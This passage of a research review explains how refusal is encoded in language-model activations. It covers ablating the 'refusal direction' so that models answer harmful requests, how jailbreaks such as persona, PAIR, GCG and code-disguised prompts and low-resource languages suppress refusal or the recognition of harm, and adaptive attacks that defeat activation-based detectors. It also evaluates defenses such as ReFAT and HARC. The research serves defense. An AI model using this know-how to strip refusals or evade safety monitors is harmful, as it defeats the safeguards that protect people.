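Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to single prompts and leaves what the harmful ones share. The researchers can then change the activations while the model runs. If *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one, they can remove the direction (ablation) or add it with strength α:

$$h_{\text{ablated}}=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r,\qquad h_{\text{added}}=h+\alpha\,\hat r$$

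Suppose activations have two dimensions and average (4, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then *r*, the difference between these averages, is (3, 0). Ablation turns an activation of (5, 2) into (0, 2), removing only the refusal component.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that largely controlled refusal. Ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. In one small model, they also found that optimized triggers suppressed the same direction, an early sign that attacks act on the mechanism behind everyday refusals. They did not establish what the direction represents, which could be harm itself or the decision to refuse.

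This mechanism may partly exist before refusal training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models, which were trained to predict text but not to chat. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In two of the three, the chat version's refusal direction also controlled refusal in the base model. The results for the third, LLaMA 1 7B, were less clear. It was the only one whose training data predated ChatGPT, so the other two may have picked up refusals from chatbot text on the web. If refusal training mostly strengthens something already present, that would help explain why it carries over to many wordings it never covered.

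### More than one direction

More than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients instead of averages to search for directions that increase refusal when added and that, when ablated, make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its answers to harmless ones. They found cones in which every direction controlled refusal. A cone consists of every combination of a few perpendicular directions with weights of zero or more. Some directions were also independent, meaning that ablating one did not alter the effect of another. Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, because later layers can mix signals that start out separate.

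Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of tasks the model can't do and of questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Ablation separated the categories more, since removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests but left the model refusing about 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories.

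A shared control of this kind would help an attacker, because anything that pushes activations the right way could disable refusals on many subjects at once. A developer also can't simply strengthen the signal, because the model would then refuse more harmless requests.

Interventions like these are better evidence of cause than a correlation between activations and refusals, but they can put a model into states that no prompt would produce. Joad and colleagues say that their experiments test whether a direction is relevant to refusal and don't establish that the model normally uses that direction when it refuses.

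### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked what the refusal direction represents. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting marks that a chat system adds after the request. They sorted plain requests into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it.

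At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, whether or not the model went on to refuse it. A few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model refused, so a harmful request that it answered now resembled harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second.

Grouping is only a correlation, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the second position might still represent harm, just wrongly for the requests the model mishandled. To test this causally, they followed a harmless request with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Here "No", normally a word of refusal, means that the request is harmless, so judging the request harmful and being pushed to refuse should lead to different answers. Adding the harmfulness direction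 changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction had therefore changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction had only pushed it toward refusing.

This separation suggests that a model might comply with unfamiliar harmful requests because it doesn't recognize the harm, and with optimized attacks because they suppress the refusal signal while leaving recognition intact. These explanations would roughly match the two mechanisms Wei and colleagues proposed, if mismatched generalization is a loss of recognition and competing objectives suppress refusal. The two kinds of robustness would then depend on different parts of the model, so training could easily improve one without the other.

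The same experiments already count against the first half of the hypothesis. The harmful requests that the models answered contained no jailbreak, and their activations still grouped with those of other harmful requests, so the models recognized the harm but failed to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal overall, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. They built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by whether the model's activations are closer to those for harmful or harmless requests. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the open model Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier that reads the text. So the harmfulness signal survived most of these attacks, but apparently not in about a quarter of cases.

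### Three attacks with three internal patterns

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals for successful attacks from three families. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B.

| Attack family | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (DAN) | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
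| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Requests disguised as code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Only the persona attack fits the hypothesis. CodeAttack looks more like the failure the hypothesis predicts for unfamiliar requests, because the model represents the prompt much as it represents a harmless one. An attacker can evidently succeed by putting a harmful request into a format where the model no longer represents it as harmful.

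In the PAIR result, the strangest of the three, the refusal signal was active but the model complied anyway. Activity along this direction may not be enough to produce a refusal, or a direction computed from plain requests may represent something different when the model reads heavily rewritten ones.

The model's recognition of harm partly returned once it began to answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm while writing, too late to change its response. Their measurement somewhat overstates the signal, because they took each family's value at the token where it peaked. A half-written harmful answer is also harmful text, so the signal may reflect the words already written and reveal little about how the model understood the request.

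The separation between harmfulness and refusal also depends on the layer. Around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, all the directions that Chua and colleagues computed lay close to one line. By layer 27, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular. Studies of the middle and late layers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether there is one mechanism or two.

Other experiments found more in common between attacks. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open models' activations on harmful requests before and after four kinds of attack. All four, including PAIR, moved the activations away from the refusal direction. When Yu and colleagues reset the component along that direction to its average value for the original requests, leaving the rest of the attacked prompt's activations unchanged, most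 of the attacks stopped working. This is causal evidence that those attacks depended on the shift. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that a vector computed from one class of jailbreaks could make quite different classes less effective.

The disagreement about PAIR may be partly a matter of definition. Yu and colleagues compute one direction from harmful and harmless prompts and describe it as a predictor of harmfulness. That direction may therefore combine the two signals that Chua and colleagues separate, recognition and refusal. If so, resetting it would restore one or both.

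### Information the model has but doesn't use

A probe can detect signs of harm that a single direction misses. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer of fixed length and fill in the words over several passes. These models therefore have activations for the answer before they have written any of it. One probe used the prompt's activations and another used the blank answer's. Both were trained on 1,024 plain harmful requests and 1,024 harmless ones. The table gives attack success rates for LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, when a detector blocks whatever it flags.

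| Test prompts | No detector | Prompt probe | Answer probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 13.9% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Past tense | 50.3% | 8.6% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| PAIR | 100% | 1.7% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| Requests nested in harmless contexts | 100% | 23.3% | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| An attack specific to diffusion models | 97.1% | 63.4% | 6.3% | 8.6% |

The past-tense row is the most useful for testing the hypothesis, because a change of tense is an ordinary rewording. LLaDA answered half of these requests, yet the prompt probe flagged about five in six of the ones it answered. In those cases, the model's activations contained the information that the request was harmful, but the model didn't act on it. Under the hypothesis, that information should have been missing.

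The prompt probe also caught nearly all the PAIR prompts, although Chua and colleagues found that PAIR suppressed the harmfulness direction. The two studies used different models, and a trained probe can combine any features across the whole prompt, whereas Chua and colleagues measured one direction at one token. A low reading on one direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost all information about the harm. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when deciding whether to refuse. The same limitation applies to Google's probes for Gemini.

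The combined detector modestly increased refusals of harmless questions, from 12.2% to 15.6% on XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. It was much less effective on another diffusion model, Dream-7B, where the nested requests still succeeded 87% of the time.

### Unfamiliar languages

Harmful requests in a little-used language are a better test of ordinary distribution shift, because the people writing them may not be trying to trick the model. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful prompts into 13 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

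They then removed the English refusal direction while the models processed requests in the other languages, and refusals fell sharply in nearly all of them. Even in Yoruba, where Google's Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of the requests, removing the direction raised the figure to 87%. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well as the English one. The models seem to use one refusal mechanism for many languages, so whatever disables it in one is likely to disable it in the others.

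If languages share the same refusal mechanism, something else must explain why models refuse so much less in some of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that models recognize harmful prompts less well in those languages. Outside English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts often overlapped, so harmful prompts produced a weaker refusal signal. This fits the first half of the hypothesis.

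*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The table includes the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are far apart and close to 0 when they overlap.

| Language | Harmful requests the model complied with | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
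| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Compliance rises as separation falls, except in the last two languages. This is a correlation across five languages, and separation might be poor only because the model performs poorly in the language. It could then comply without giving much useful help.

Ivanova also tested the hypothesis more directly by adding the English refusal direction, which bypasses recognition and pushes the model straight toward refusing. If lost recognition were the only problem, this should fix it. It did in Belarusian, where compliance fell from about 24% to 1%. But compliance fell only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. A stronger push might have done more, but at this strength the refusal direction was less effective in the languages the model knew least. The failure seems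 to involve both recognition and refusal.

Removing a direction has little room to show an effect in these languages, since the model hardly refuses to begin with. Ivanova therefore calculates the share of the remaining refusals that ablation eliminates:

$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}}$$

where *c* is the compliance rate. A rise from 88% to 94% looks small, but it removes half of the refusals that were left. By this measure the English direction eliminated at least 56% of the remaining refusals in every language Ivanova used as a target. The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had almost no effect of this kind, even on their own languages, and in some cases compliance fell. So the shared mechanism that Wang and colleagues found extends to poorly covered languages, but researchers can't reliably find it by studying those languages.

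Changing a question's format can also interfere with refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares how closely a model's activations align with the refusal direction on multiple-choice and open-ended questions about hazardous knowledge. It attributes lost refusals to the requirement to answer with a single letter. Multiple choice is a common exam format, so refusal can be suppressed without a deliberate attack.

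### Training a model to refuse without its main signal

If attacks work by suppressing one direction, a developer could train the model to refuse without it. Yu and colleagues call their version refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT. During training they remove the refusal direction from the activations for a harmful request with probability *p*, and reward the model for refusing anyway:

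$$L=-p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f(y\mid x,\ r\text{ removed})\big]-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log f(y'\mid x')\big]$$

Here *f* is the probability the model gives to a text, *y* is a refusal of the harmful request *x*, and *y′* is a helpful answer to the harmless request *x′*. The direction shifts as the model learns, so it is recomputed every four steps. Setting *p* to zero gives ordinary refusal training on the same data, which allows a clean comparison.

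The comparison also includes latent adversarial training, which searches at each step for the change in activations that makes a harmful answer most likely, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. ReFAT replaces the search with a single known direction and needs far less computation. The first three columns of figures give the share of requests that ended in a harmful answer. The last column gives the approximate share of harmless XSTest questions the model refused.

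| Model and training | Plain requests | GCG | PAIR | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no added training | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B, no added training | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 7.6% |
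| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 13.5% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 11.6% |
| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 5.8% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 11.6% |

On Llama, refusal training halved the failures on plain requests but did not reduce the success of either search. ReFAT cut attack success by more than half but did worse than refusal training on plain requests. A third model, Gemma 7B, failed on about 5% of plain requests after either method, while GCG's success rate was 54.7% after refusal training and 11.6% after ReFAT. Because the two methods use the same data, this is good evidence that resistance to attack can improve with little or no gain on plain requests. On Mistral, however, ReFAT was clearly better against both plain requests and attacks.

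Latent adversarial training reduced Llama's failures by about two-thirds both on plain requests and under GCG attacks. That looks like a gain in both kinds of robustness, but Yu and colleagues used a model that another team had trained, so its training data may account for some of the difference.

The plain requests were new to the models but came from standard English collections, so they are only a mild shift from the training data. The over-refusal figures are probably too favorable as well, because ReFAT's training data included 150 XSTest examples and the test used 100 others from the same collection.

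In the examples Yu and colleagues give of attacks that still succeeded, GCG had also pushed the model into answering in another language or in heavy slang, which is very different from the standard English prompts used to compute the refusal direction. Some ordinary users might encounter the same weakness, though a few examples can't show how common it is. Yu and colleagues recommend computing the direction from more varied language, which might help those users and make successful attacks harder to find.

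### Tying recognition to refusal

HARC, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, tries to make the model refuse whenever it registers harm. Let *c*₁ be the cosine similarity between the activations at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and *c*₂ the similarity between those at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. On harmful requests, Chua and colleagues add the penalty

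$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max(0,\,m-c_1)+\max(0,\,m-c_2)$$

which disappears only when both signals exceed the margin *m*. On harmless requests they penalize either signal for rising above zero. They apply the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that recognition during writing can still lead to a refusal.

HARC was compared with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with representation rerouting, the method behind Circuit Breakers. Representation rerouting diverts the activations for harmful content from their usual path so that the model can't continue the answer.

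| Model and training | PAIR | CodeAttack | Average of four attacks | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added training | 47.0% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal training | 4.7% | 45.5% | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rerouting | 11.7% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 6.0% | 29.0% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no added training | 74.8% | 41.7% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
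| Qwen2.5 7B, refusal training | 15.7% | 50.5% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rerouting | 51.5% | 39.2% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 14.0% | 34.0% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC reduced attack success and over-refusal on both models. Another method in the comparison cut the average attack success rate on Qwen to 1.9%, but the resulting model refused every harmless XSTest question.

Defense against CodeAttack improved least. After training, persona and PAIR prompts produced activations like those of plain harmful requests, while code-disguised prompts still resembled harmless ones. Chua and colleagues explain that their method strengthens an existing signal, and these prompts produce almost none. Coupling therefore repairs failures in which the signal appears at some point, and does little where it is missing. It should likewise help only slightly with requests in Bashkir, where harmful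 and harmless prompts are hard to tell apart. The comparison does not include plain new requests, so the benefit to shift robustness is a prediction.

Adding preference training (DPO) to HARC cut CodeAttack's success rate to 6% on Llama. On Qwen it cut that rate to 19%, but the average success rate across the four attacks doubled to 26% because other attacks succeeded more often.

### Attackers who know which signal to avoid

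None of the attacks used to test HARC were designed to account for the coupling, which Chua and colleagues list as a limitation. An attack that was might succeed. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against another defense, representation rerouting, and it succeeded on every request.

Detectors that read activations have the same weakness. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-examined a detector that looks for two signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks. Its developers had reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings, including attacks adjusted to weaken one signal. Derya and Sunar designed an attack around how the detector decides, and it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average on Llama 3 8B. The signals could identify familiar attacks, but an attacker could search for prompts that kept them within acceptable limits and still produced a harmful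 answer.

Derya and Sunar then built a detector that compares how closely the model's activations align with the refusal direction across several layers and token positions. An attacker must suppress refusal to jailbreak the model, and the detector checks for traces of that suppression. Their best attack against it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They designed both the defense and the attack, though, so outsiders may do better.

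Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because the experiments require access to activations. Size can change the results. Without HARC, CodeAttack succeeded on 68.8% of requests against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, about twice its rate against the 8-billion-parameter version, perhaps because the larger model follows disguised requests better. HARC lowered the larger model's rate to 24.2%. The harmfulness and refusal directions separated at similar relative depths in both models. For now, only companies with access to the activations of the largest commercial models can check whether the directions separate in the same way there.
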